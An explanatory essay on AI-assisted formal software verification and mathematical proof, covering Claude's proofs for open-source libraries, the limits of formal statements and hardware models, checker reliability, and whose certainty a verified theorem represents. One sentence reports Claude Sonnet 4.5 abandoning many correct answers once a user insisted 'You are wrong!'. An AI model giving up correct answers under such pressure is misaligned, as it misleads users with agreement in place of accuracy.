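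Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs use). RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* explains the method. Claude turned existing tests into exact mathematical statements and wrote proofs of them, which a separate program, Rocq, checked. When Claude found a bug, it corrected the code and proved the statement for the new version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, which helps explain why years of testing had missed it.

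The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they apply to inputs under 64 MB. A proof can cover every input of that size, which testing cannot do because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

People could do this before, but very slowly. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) estimates that it took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

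### What can still be wrong

The greatest remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. Suppose the owner of a building wants proof that one master key opens every door, but the formal statement is that every door has a key that opens it. The two statements contain the same ideas in a different order. A checker would correctly accept a proof of the second, but that proof wouldn't show that a single key opens every door.

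A statement proved about a program can be true and still leave out something important. For example, a sorting program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement that its output be in order. Anthropic's proofs show that the libraries finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a grey square could also meet these conditions. Tolmach and Klaus conclude in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make.

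The people who publish these proofs acknowledge this risk. Anthropic notes in its documentation for VP ≠ VNP that Lean checks the statements in the formal files, but that this doesn't automatically make them an accurate version of everything in the paper. But a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so a mathematician who could never read the whole proof may be able to check the statement and its definitions in a few days.

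A proof about software also depends on how well its mathematical model matches the real machine. Anthropic's proofs concern a mathematical model of RISC-V, a type of processor, and of the Linux operating system, and cover only programs that do one thing at a time. If a real chip behaves differently from the model, the theorem is still true but may not apply to the chip. In its notes on another project, the Ethereum Foundation lists what users of a Lean proof still have to trust, including the official description of the processor, the tools that translate code into Lean, and the theorem statements and axioms.

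The checker could have a bug too. Lean has had some, so programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in all the others. These precautions got a serious test when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. Two of the checkers they used, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Those proofs need axioms and a checker of their own, so people still have to take something on trust, though less than before.

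Hardware can also fail, for example when a stray particle changes a bit in memory. If a second machine runs the check and gets the same result, such an accident becomes an implausible explanation for it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes a second build of Alpöge's proof, on an isolated computer, that exactly reproduced a file of more than 61 billion bytes.

Even a perfect check may not establish whether an answer is true. Anthropic's FlashProve, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. If the model had answered "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France, FlashProve could prove that the answer came from that model. Lean couldn't check the answer either, because a country's capital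 is a matter of law and record.

### Whose certainty is it?

Lisikh regards tools as attachments that leave the model itself unchanged. The model's parameters are indeed the same before and after Lean accepts a proof, but people also rely on tools. An accountant who multiplies 4,817 by 392 on a calculator gets 1,888,264. Few accountants could do this in their heads or explain the calculator's circuits. But nobody would call the figure a guess, because the accountant chose the right calculation, entered the digits correctly and had good reason to trust the calculator.

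If "certain" means having a proof, the certainty belongs to the theorem. VP ≠ VNP follows from the axioms whether or not any person or machine is confident of it.

If certainty means treating a claim as settled, a model may or may not be certain of a theorem that Lean has verified. Lean's result becomes part of the text the model reads, and the model could rely on it in every later step. It could also abandon the theorem as soon as a user writes "You are wrong!", as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with many of its correct answers. An accountant who gave up a checked sum that easily would seem not to understand what the calculator was for, although the sum would still be right.

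The complete system can be more dependable than the model inside it. If the software releases a proof only after Lean accepts it, the model's confidence, whether too low or too high, has no effect on what is released. A user who wants a guarantee should therefore examine the whole system, including the step that wrote the formal statement. Lisikh could fairly reply that the guarantee comes from Lean, but Lean cannot find a proof by itself.

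Nobody has followed all 17 million lines of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so readers rely on reports that several programs accepted it. Those reports are testimony about an observation, so they can give readers empirical certainty, even though the subject is mathematics. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet. The Lean and Mathlib communities are still waiting for a paper that explains the proof's new ideas.
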